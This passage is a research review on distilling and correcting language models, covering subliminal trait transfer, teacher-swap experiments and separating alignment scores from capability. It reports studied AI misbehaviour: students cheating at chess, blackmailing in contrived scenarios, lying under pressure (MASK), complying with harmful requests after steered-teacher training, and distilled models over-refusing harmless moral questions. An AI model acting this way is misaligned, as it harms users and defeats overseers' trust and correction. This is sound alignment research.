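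These scores are weak evidence about values. About two-thirds of the June questions came from trivia, academic exams and reading comprehension. Trivia accounts for roughly 4 of CLAIR's 7.65 points, since accuracy on it rose from 34.3% to 49.2%, while accuracy on the MMLU questions fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. Even the trivia gain may not be imported knowledge, because the student trained on choices between its own answers reached 42.4%. The questions closest to values were a set of 20 on everyday social situations, where CLAIR gained a single question. GPT-4-turbo's instructions didn't mention values either. They asked for clearer, more correct and more engaging answers, which describes a facts edit, so CLAIR covers only the last comparison in the list above.

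A newer experiment found that training on edits worked better than training on fresh answers, even under supervised fine-tuning. In *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision model to read analogue clocks and to reorder shuffled pieces of a photograph, two tasks it could hardly do beforehand. GPT-5.5 either edited the model's failed attempts or wrote its own solutions. On clocks, accuracy reached 85.8% after training on edits and 76.4% after training on fresh solutions. On photographs, it reached 79.3% and 72.5%. The student also kept slightly more of its earlier abilities after training on edits. A likely reason is that the edits had lower perplexity, with a median of 3.29 compared with 8.16 for GPT-5.5's own solutions.

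These tasks have one short answer that a program can check, so an edit can include everything the student needs, and a fresh solution mainly adds unfamiliar wording. On UltraFeedback's open-ended questions, a fresh answer can add much more. The minimal edit doesn't necessarily transfer less capability than the fresh answer.

### Which parts of a correction students learn from

Some older work kept the mistake in the training text. *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gave student models a mathematics problem with a wrong solution and trained them to write GPT-4's correction. Each correction identified the faulty step, explained the error and finished the solution correctly. Adding these corrections to ordinary worked solutions raised LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy on grade-school problems from 81.4% to 83.5%.

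The researchers then checked whether the students had improved only because they saw more solutions. They turned the corrected solutions into ordinary answers and added more worked solutions until both training sets had 5.8 million tokens. Students trained on the version with mistakes still scored higher, by 83.5% to 82.1% for the 70-billion-parameter student and by 65.7% to 64.2% for a 13-billion one. These leads are small for a test of 1,319 questions, where the standard error is about one point, and the researchers reported each student's best checkpoint. They also removed parts of the corrections one at a time. Removing the explanation or the corrected solution hurt accuracy considerably, while removing the name of the faulty step mattered less. Explanations may matter for values too, which is a reason to test corrections with and without them.

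In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used no stronger teacher. Their students revised their own answers after learning whether they were right. Each training example contained the first attempt, a sentence acknowledging whether it was correct, and the successful revision. Training on 6,000 of these examples raised average accuracy on eight mathematics and programming tests from 49.8% to 57.6% for a Qwen student and from 41.1% to 50.3% for an Olmo student. Training on solutions to 15,000 problems from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, raised the averages only to 50.0% and 42.4%. The form of the training text evidently mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote it. But the students' answers also became much longer, because they had learned to revise partway through.

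*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) reports a pilot with a less encouraging result. The researchers collected mathematics questions that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B answered correctly only some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol marked an error in each wrong attempt and wrote an instruction for repairing it. A frozen copy of the student, which could also see a worked solution, then continued from the error. The researchers kept the continuations that reached the correct answer and made sense without the worked solution, and trained the student to produce them from the same point.

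| Measure | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen corrections | 0.414 | 0.361 | 0.418 | 0.385 |
| Recovery from a given error (%) | 91.5 | 87.7 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| Same questions from the start (%) | 88.0 | 87.2 | 87.5 | 90.6 |
| Five mathematics competitions (%) | 60.4 | 53.2 | 62.5 | 60.1 |

Both students became better at predicting corrections they had not seen, but neither became reliably better at recovering from errors. The test of recovery was weak. Only 25 of the smaller student's 125 questions and 20 of the larger student's 102 were for testing, so a single question changes the score by four or five percentage points. The students were also already right about nine times in ten, which left little room for improvement. The pilot therefore can't show that such corrections are useless, but it does show that a lower loss on unseen corrections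 is no evidence of changed behaviour, so a developer who reports only the loss has not measured alignment.

The fall in competition accuracy was measured on a larger test and over three training runs. In another control with the smaller student, Qiu and Agarwal replaced the corrections with recoveries that the student had written without help, starting from the same errors and matched for length. Competition accuracy was 59.5% with the recoveries and 53.2% with the corrections. The same model wrote both sets of text, so neither the teacher's strength nor its general style explains the gap. Perhaps a writer who can see the answer leaves out the doubts and checks that an unaided student needs. When comparing edits, the developer should therefore give the teacher the same reference material for every version, or none.

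### Corrections that made answers less harmful

These experiments measured mathematics, vision and general knowledge. An older study by Ji and colleagues covers harmfulness. They trained a small model, Aligner, to read a question and another model's draft and write an improved answer. It learned from about 50,000 corrections by GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators, who left good drafts as they were. Aligner made better corrections when it was first trained to copy drafts unchanged.

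The researchers also fine-tuned the drafting model, Alpaca-7B, directly on the same corrections. Its answers were about as harmless as the original Alpaca-7B's answers after Aligner had corrected them. Judges found the Aligner-corrected answers more helpful, with a win rate 23.1 percentage points above their loss rate. This suggests that a model can learn to avoid harm from the corrected text alone, but that seeing the draft helps it keep what was useful.

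The training loss made an even larger difference. In another experiment, Aligner corrected Alpaca-7B's drafts, and Alpaca-7B was then trained on the corrections. After supervised fine-tuning, its wins over the original model exceeded its losses by 63.7% of comparisons on harmlessness and 14.0% on helpfulness. After DPO, which treated each correction as preferred to its draft, the margins were +57.1% and −51.3%. The researchers attributed the drop in helpfulness to cautious answers with little content. A comparison between versions of a correction should therefore use the same training loss for all of them. The experiment doesn't show whether values or facts made the answers less harmful, because the corrections aimed at helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty together.

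### Checking that an edit changes only values

A values edit is only useful if it leaves the facts unchanged, and teachers tend to change more than they should. In *Reviser* (2026), three general-purpose models asked to edit texts rewrote almost all of them. Two small models trained to rewrite whole texts did worse at removing slanted wording than copying the original would have. Stronger teachers are probably more careful, but GPT-4-turbo's remark about Paris shows that they also add material.

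A strict instruction helps limit what the teacher changes. The prompt in *Edit, Don't Imitate* (2026), written for solutions to problems with figures, tells the teacher to copy the text verbatim, change only the spans that are wrong, and keep the student's style and voice. For a values edit, the developer would add a description of the value at stake and forbid new facts. A developer can also train the editor to change less. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) did this by rewarding a code-repair model for working programs and for small edits. But the size of an edit doesn't show what kind of content it changes, since adding "not" to a sentence can reverse either a fact or a recommendation.

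The first check is a word-by-word comparison, or *diff*, of each draft with its edit. It lists every insertion, deletion and replacement, including those a reader would overlook. Raters then label each change as fact, reasoning, clarity or style, value, or mixed, without knowing which kind of edit the teacher was asked for. At least two raters should label the same sample. Their raw agreement is misleading if most changes fall under one label, so the usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

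$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is how often they agree and *p<sub>e</sub>* is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% of changes and chance would give 70%, kappa is only 0.5, and the definitions of the labels need work before anyone relies on them. Edits with a change labelled fact or mixed go back to the teacher. If the second attempt fails too, the developer should drop the prompt from every version, so that the students still train on the same questions.

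Labels can miss facts that an edit only implies. The student can learn from "Please don't double the dose" that doubling it is dangerous, even though the sentence states no pharmacology. Whether that fact is new depends on whether the student could already state it before training. In the example above, the draft had already mentioned bleeding. If it had not, the developer would need to ask the untrained student about the combination many times, in neutral words, and keep the edit only if most answers named the danger.

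Leakage is then the share of values edits that state or imply at least one fact that is in neither the prompt nor the draft and that the student could not supply when asked. Suppose raters find 15 such edits in a random sample of 500. The estimated leakage is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 5%, so a set of 10,000 edits would include about 200 to 500 that leak facts. That could be enough to raise the student's score on an alignment test that covers the same drugs. If the student trained on values edits answers more factual questions correctly on the neutral exam than the student trained on untouched drafts, the edits have also raised its capability.

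## Checking for teacher traits that travel with any text

Even if a values edit reveals no new facts, it can teach the student more than the correction, because a model can pick up its teacher's tendencies from unrelated text. Suppose the teacher that corrects the warfarin drafts generally flatters people less than the student does. Training on that teacher's recipes or travel tips might then make the student less flattering too. If the student's alignment score rose after training on the corrections, the developer would credit them with a change that any text by this teacher could have produced. The change in propensity can be real and welcome, but it isn't evidence that correcting values works, and unwanted traits can spread the same way.

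### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues described an extreme case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a teacher a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) telling it that it loved owls, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest, without the system prompt. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before. The preference transferred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

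Their explanation depends on this shared starting point. In simplified form, suppose that both models start with parameters θ<sub>0</sub> and that the teacher then moves a small distance Δ. Its output on an input *x* changes by about *J*Δ, where *J* contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. The student, still at θ<sub>0</sub>, takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. It moves by η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ, where η is the step size, and the overlap between the two movements is

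$$\Delta\cdot(\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta)=\eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The overlap is never negative, whatever *x* is, so even training on a list of numbers cannot push the student away from the teacher's change. A student that started from different weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The argument covers one small step and doesn't show how far the student moves or which behaviours change. It also doesn't directly cover the owl teacher, which had the same parameters as the student and differed only in its prompt. For that case, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a system prompt acts much like a *steering vector*, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's text.

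Liking owls is also very different from having a value. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that these experiments do not show whether the student acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept that the teacher favours. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested cheating, which is closer to what alignment tests measure. They steered a Qwen model to cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board, and trained students on number sequences it wrote. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than the text alone.

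A student can also gain a capability from text unrelated to it. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 general instructions, removing anything that mentioned counting or spelling. Training on the text of these answers raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts, scored 26.6%. A better score on a capability test therefore doesn't prove that the corrections contained the relevant knowledge. A student from another model family, Nemotron, gained almost nothing from the same teacher, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

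### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix *W* becomes

$$W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the addition, and the rank *r* limits the number of directions in which the weights can change. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the context. One student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when there was none.

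Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trace the peak at middling ranks to Nief and colleagues' use of one learning rate, or step size, for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

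Full fine-tuning can also transfer traits, but it needs much more data. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, an earlier post on the same work, reports that full fine-tuning approached the low-rank results as the number of examples grew towards a million. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also reports transfer under full fine-tuning, in a model with 160 million parameters.

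Subliminal learning is therefore not an artefact of LoRA, but Nief and colleagues were right that it depends heavily on the training settings. A developer who trains all the weights on 10,000 corrections probably has less to worry about than one who trains a low-rank addition. Settings meant to keep a student close to its original state can make it acquire more of the trait. With 10,000 examples, a rank-256 student barely acquired the trait, but when Feng and colleagues penalised large weight changes, it did so about as strongly as an unpenalised rank-8 student. Their figures are close to a worst case, because for each setting they report results at the learning rate that produced the strongest trait in a student that still wrote coherently.

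They also found that direct questions can miss a trait. Many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's favourite in answers to everyday questions. A developer looking for flattery should therefore examine ordinary conversations as well as questions designed to provoke it.

### Transfer between models with different starting points

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student must share a starting point. They used small Pythia and OLMo models that differ in known ways, such as their initial weights or the order of their training data. Students trained on number sequences written by teachers with a favourite animal, while control students trained on numbers from the unaltered models. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did, and by how much those students typically exceeded their matched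 controls.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, with different architectures | 14 | 2.5 |

In every row, more students beat all the controls than chance would explain, so transfer doesn't require a shared starting point. This doesn't contradict Cloud and colleagues, who showed mathematically only that a shared start is enough to pull the student towards the teacher. But the effect was usually small between models with different initial weights. The largest effects between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, so ordinary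 fine-tuning may transfer less.

A teacher's traits can also reach a student through prose. In experiments on phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference answers ordinary instructions, and the preference passes to students from other model families even after filters have removed every reference to it. Feng and colleagues report that later work attributes this to subtle hints left in the answers, which people and judge models can often identify by reading. Since corrections are prose, a teacher from another family is more likely to influence the student through such hints than through hidden statistical patterns.

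### Swapping the teacher on 10,000 fixed prompts

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported an experiment much closer to real model development. The team had already found that versions of Gemini given only supervised fine-tuning after pre-training scored close to the production models on a range of safety tests, so the fine-tuning data was an obvious place to look for the source of unwanted behaviour. Removing examples of such behaviour from the data had worked surprisingly poorly, and the team wanted to know why.

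It studied three traits of Gemini: negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong; date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026 when it summarises documents from that year; and blackmail in a contrived scenario that gives the model an opportunity for it.

The student was the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash. The team drew 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model without these traits, and paired the same prompts with four sets of answers. One set was the answers already in Olmo's data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another.

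Students trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers blackmailed and doubted the date, while students trained on the Olmo answers largely did not. The prompts and the starting model were the same, so the answers must have caused the difference. The student's scores also followed the teacher's when Kimi and GLM were the teachers. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference to it.

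The Olmo model itself, trained on its own data, hardly ever blackmailed. But a judge model that read its reasoning found that it almost never noticed the opportunity, so its low score probably reflects limited capability and not restraint. Gemini 3 Flash trained on the Olmo answers is a better example of restraint. It recognised the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, and it had the lowest blackmail rate when it did, which is the comparison that separates propensity from capability here. (A model may also notice an opportunity without writing so in its reasoning.)

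The team then mixed the two sets of answers. When it chose between Gemini's and Olmo's answer at random for each prompt, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, while blackmail appeared with relatively few Gemini answers. The team learned more from runs in which it treated a small group of prompts differently from the rest. For date confusion, the group was the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it was the 540 prompts where either model role-played.

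| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Largely absent |
| None, prompts deleted | Gemini's | Present |
| None, prompts deleted | Olmo's | Largely absent |

Replacing Gemini's answers to 5–7% of the prompts removed the trait, but deleting those prompts did almost nothing. Deletion probably leaves the student with no examples of how to behave in such situations, so it extrapolates from the teacher's other answers. Replacement gives it examples of different behaviour. If a developer deletes every correction that shows an unwanted trait and the trait remains, it may still have come from the teacher. Having another model rewrite those corrections is a better test of where the trait came from.

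Blackmail was also easy to bring back. Adding almost any group of Gemini answers to the Olmo data increased it. One such group was 89 answers to safety-dataset prompts that one of the models had refused. Those answers made up less than 1% of the training set and had no obvious connection to blackmail.

The team gave two reasons for doubting that subliminal learning was responsible. The first was that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different initial weights. Tang and colleagues' results weaken this argument considerably, because different initial weights no longer rule out subliminal learning. But if small models are a guide, different initial weights still make a strong effect less likely.

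The second was that students did not simply copy their teachers. They doubted the date less and blackmailed more than their teachers did. But subliminal learning doesn't always copy the teacher's trait exactly either. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal and trained students on their unrelated outputs. In 75.3% of 900 cases, the student's probability of naming some other option rose more than its probability of naming the teacher's favourite. For instance, a teacher that liked emerald could shift its student further towards green than towards emerald. Teacher and student always shared a starting model in these experiments, so the result doesn't establish what happened with Gemini.

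The selected prompts provide better evidence for the team's view. Gemini's answers about dates were enough to produce date confusion, and its role-play was enough to produce blackmail, which suggests that the student was generalising from visible content. But deleting those prompts did not remove the traits, so the teacher's remaining answers must have carried them in some form. Mild, visible versions of the same behaviour seem the most plausible explanation, but a subliminal contribution is harder to rule out than it was in June.

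### Safety habits that transfer unevenly

Training on a teacher's text can improve some of a model's safety behaviors while worsening others. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (June 2026) compared ordinary assistant models with reasoning models distilled from stronger teachers. The study covers open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and its figures are averages over several of them.

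| Measure (%) | Ordinary assistants | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.72 | 20.28 |
| Toxicity score, instructed to avoid toxicity | 13.46 | 13.77 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.91 | 10.50 |
| Stereotyped answers, general jailbreak | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.14 | 52.49 |
| Refusals to harmless questions about morals | 0.52 | 32.00 |
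| Private data leaked, after examples of refusal | 22.36 | 5.12 |
| Private data leaked, after examples of disclosure | 96.53 | 49.70 |

Toxicity stayed close to its original level, and the distilled models protected private data much better. But they gave about twice as many stereotyped answers under neutral instructions and refused nearly a third of harmless moral questions. A developer could therefore report that safety had clearly improved or worsened, depending on whether they tested only privacy or only stereotyping.

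Kini and colleagues suggest that distillation can spread a teacher's biases, but they did not vary the teacher while holding the rest of the training fixed, so the source of the bias is uncertain. At least one comparison also uses the wrong baseline. DeepSeek built its 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model from a Qwen mathematics model, but the study compares it with Qwen's general assistant. The mathematics model may never have had some of the safety habits that the distilled model lacks. The training recipe matters too, since models in a separate group, fine-tuned on written-out reasoning, had a toxicity score of 41.93% under neutral instructions.

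Transfer can also be uneven in a helpful way. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) of Redwood Research found that a student can gain capability from a teacher while taking on much less of an unrelated preference.

### Subtracting the effect of neutral text

To measure how much a teacher passes on through any text, the developer trains a fresh copy of the student on the teacher's answers to neutral prompts, which should give the teacher no opportunity to show the value that the corrections address. For the warfarin corrections, questions about grammar or geography would work, but other medical questions or requests for feedback on someone's plans would not. The developer trains a second copy on the student's own answers to the same prompts, because fine-tuning can change a score regardless of who wrote the text.

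If *S* is the alignment score after training, the effect of the corrections beyond general trait transfer is

$$\big[S(\text{corrections})-S(\text{drafts})\big]-\big[S(\text{teacher, neutral})-S(\text{student, neutral})\big]$$

Suppose training on corrections gives a score of 74 and training on untouched drafts gives 60. Training on the teacher's responses to neutral prompts gives 65, and training on the student's own responses to them gives 61. The corrections appear to add 14 points, but any text by this teacher would probably have added 4 of those, which leaves 10.

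König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, used a similar subtraction for a harmful trait. They steered teachers to refuse less, had them answer harmless prompts, and trained students that started from the same model. Controls trained on the unsteered teachers' answers to the same prompts. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests, compared with 4% without steering. Its student complied with 60% and the control student with 6%. The share of the teacher's change that reached the student was therefore

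$$\frac{60-6}{92-4}\approx 0.61$$

Llama-2 was more resistant. When its teacher complied with 45% of harmful requests, its student complied with 5% and the control with 2%. With stronger steering, the teacher complied with 94% and the student with 25%. Neutral text from the same teacher can therefore have almost no effect at one strength of a trait and a large effect at another, so a developer can't assume a fixed rate of transfer. König and colleagues tested only 100 harmful requests, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

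The neutral runs should match the correction runs in number of examples, answer length, training settings and form of text. Matching the learning rate and LoRA rank is especially important because both strongly affect transfer. A correction keeps part of the student's draft, so neutral answers that the teacher writes from scratch contain more of its own text and may exaggerate the effect. Having the teacher correct the student's drafts on neutral prompts avoids this, as long as those drafts need about as much editing as the ones in the correction runs.

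Neutral answers also need screening, because a few answers on a different subject can shift a behaviour, as Gemini's 89 answers to safety prompts did in Google DeepMind's experiment. The developer can use a judge model to flag neutral answers that refuse, moralise, flatter or disagree with the user, then have the student rewrite those answers and repeat the run. A large drop in the trait would suggest that visible examples had carried it. Zhao and Zhong found that students often shift towards a related trait, so the tests should cover traits related to the value in question. For flattery, these might include false reassurance, deference to experts and needless disagreement.

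The subtraction assumes that the effects of neutral text and corrections add up, but they may not, since a student that has already moved most of the way towards its teacher has less room to move further. The neutral runs also capture any style and general skill that the teacher passes on. A developer who has already subtracted the effect of restyled drafts would therefore remove part of the style gain twice, so it is better to report the two adjustments separately. Some traits may appear only when the teacher writes about values, and neutral text would miss these. Repeating the comparison with a teacher from another family, as in the earlier comparison of teachers, can show whether the remaining gain depends on which teacher wrote the corrections.

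Subtracting one difference from another also adds noise. With 500 test questions and scores near 70%, each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The final figure combines four scores, so its standard error is about 4 points if the scores are independent. The 10-point gain in the example would be fairly convincing, but the 4-point trait effect could easily be chance. Using the same questions in every run usually reduces the error. As before, each run should be repeated with several random seeds.

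## Scoring alignment separately from capability

Comparing teachers or kinds of edit takes extra training runs, which someone judging another developer's claim usually can't arrange. Often they have only the student's test scores from before and after training. They can still use scores to tell how much of an alignment result is due to capability, but only if capability is scored separately.

### The capability score

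*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method for scoring alignment separately from capability. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They began with a table that had one row for each of 26 chat models and one column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU, medical exam questions and grade-school mathematics. Scores spread more widely on some benchmarks than on others, so they standardised each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then looked for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Its weights are the *first principal component*, and a model's capability score is

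$$C_i=\sum_j B_{ij}\,w_j$$

where *B<sub>ij</sub>* is the standardised score of model *i* on benchmark *j* and *w<sub>j</sub>* is that benchmark's weight. This one number captured 70.8% of the variance in the table. In the examples they list, it ran from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

The last step was to rank the models by capability and again by their score on a safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and to compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Without ties this is

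$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *m* is the number of models. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%.

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with them is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues counted correlations under 40% as low.

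| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Two-turn conversations, graded by a judge model | 78.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Human votes between two answers | 62.1 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5 |
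| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that get around safeguards | −31.4 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5 |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the two benchmarks that measure human preference, are the ones developers have most often used as evidence of alignment. ETHICS and the sycophancy test both concern moral conduct but are at opposite ends of the table, probably because ETHICS measures what a model knows about right and wrong, while the sycophancy test measures what it does.

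An alignment score that has a strongly negative correlation with capability is not independent of it. The more capable models in this set flattered users more, so a student that became more capable without flattering users more may have done better than its unchanged score suggests.

### What newer models show

These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier. In *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a post about the study, the researchers warned that the correlations would change. TruthfulQA scores had tracked capability less closely among weaker models, and the researchers thought sycophancy scores might also come to track it more closely as models improved.

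Later studies found weaker links between capability and safety, at least for behaviour under pressure. Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.10 between Chatbot Arena ratings and the avoidance of harmful tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared capability, measured as the average of standardised MMLU and GPQA scores, with how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Across 21 models from 2024 and 2025 the correlation was −0.44, so more capable models tended to behave worse. Across 40 models it was −0.16, but the data can't establish whether the link really weakened.

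Correlations between benchmarks are especially unreliable when they come from a small set of models. Wang and colleagues first found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across eighteen. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Safety also has no single score that can be compared with capability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers to eight safety benchmarks from up to 192 models. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variation between models. Three factors explained 77%: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. Strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness. Models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless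 ones, so scores on the benchmarks concerned were negatively correlated (−0.67 to −0.77). A student that only becomes stricter will therefore gain on one safety test and lose on another.

Benchmarks can also be mislabeled. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks described as measuring the same thing often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported test of bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

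A single capability score is also a simplification, and it can miss the skill that the corrections taught. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds a general factor, with positive correlations between all the benchmarks it compares, but the correlation between a programming test and a hard knowledge test was only 0.04. Some of its correlations rest on as few as five models.

### Why a correlation doesn't settle one training run

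A correlation across models compares different models, while correction training changes a single model. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so capability and alignment can rise together without one causing the other. When Wang and colleagues looked only at models from the same developer, the correlations varied in sign and averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks.

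A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability across models can therefore still be useful in a before-and-after comparison. If the student's MT-Bench score rises while its results on every relevant capability test stay flat, greater capability is a poor explanation for the rise, though a change in style may still be a good one.

A benchmark can still reward capability even if its scores have almost no correlation with capability across models. Suppose a test scores models on whether they reject dangerous medical plans. Larger models know more pharmacology, which helps them spot the danger, but they are also more likely to agree with the user, and the two effects might cancel out across models. A student model that learned only pharmacology from training would still score higher.

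Anyone judging a claimed alignment gain has to separate capability from propensity in the student's own results. The three main ways are to use a test designed so that extra capability doesn't raise the score, to subtract the gain that capability would predict, or to count only the cases that the student understood.

### Tests that control for capability by design

Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, shows what a change in design can do. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes it splits into two parts,

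$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

where *c* is the stated confidence and *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. A model that always claims 60% and is right 60% of the time has no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.24. One that claims 95% and is right 90% of the time is slightly overconfident, but it scores about 0.09, which is better because lower is better. The second part rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5% across chat models, while calibration error alone, in its square-root form, correlated at only 20.1%.

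*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to honesty by comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs instead of the truth. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. Separately, the model answers neutral questions about the same fact three times, plus two indirect questions if the fact is yes-or-no. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.

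A judge model then extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, the model has lied. If the belief contradicts the facts, the model is inaccurate, which is scored separately. Evasive answers and missing beliefs don't count as lies. Hand labels for 150 examples agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time.

In the warfarin case, a student that says the drugs don't interact because it believes they don't is wrong but honest. A student that names the bleeding risk when asked neutrally, but denies it to a man who hopes to hear that he can take both drugs, is lying. Learning more pharmacology can't by itself make that student honest, because it already knows about the risk.

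Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated with accuracy at 87.3% and with honesty at −59.9%. The honesty correlation may be misleading, because a model can't lie about something when it has no belief about it. The table gives some of the published results, and its last column is calculated from them, excluding evasions and cases where the model had no belief.

| Model | Honest (%) | Lied (%) | Accurate belief (%) | Lies among clear statements (%) |
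|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 23.0 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 23.5 | 62.0 | 56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 82.2 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 78.6 | 67 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 72.5 | 82 |

The smallest Llama lied less often than any other model in the study, mostly because it rarely had a belief to contradict. When it did make a clear statement, it lied about half the time, more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. MASK reports a similar check that excluded only the cases without a belief, which weakened the link between computing power and dishonesty but didn't eliminate it. The link did disappear on a stricter measure that required a model to stay honest through ten attempts.

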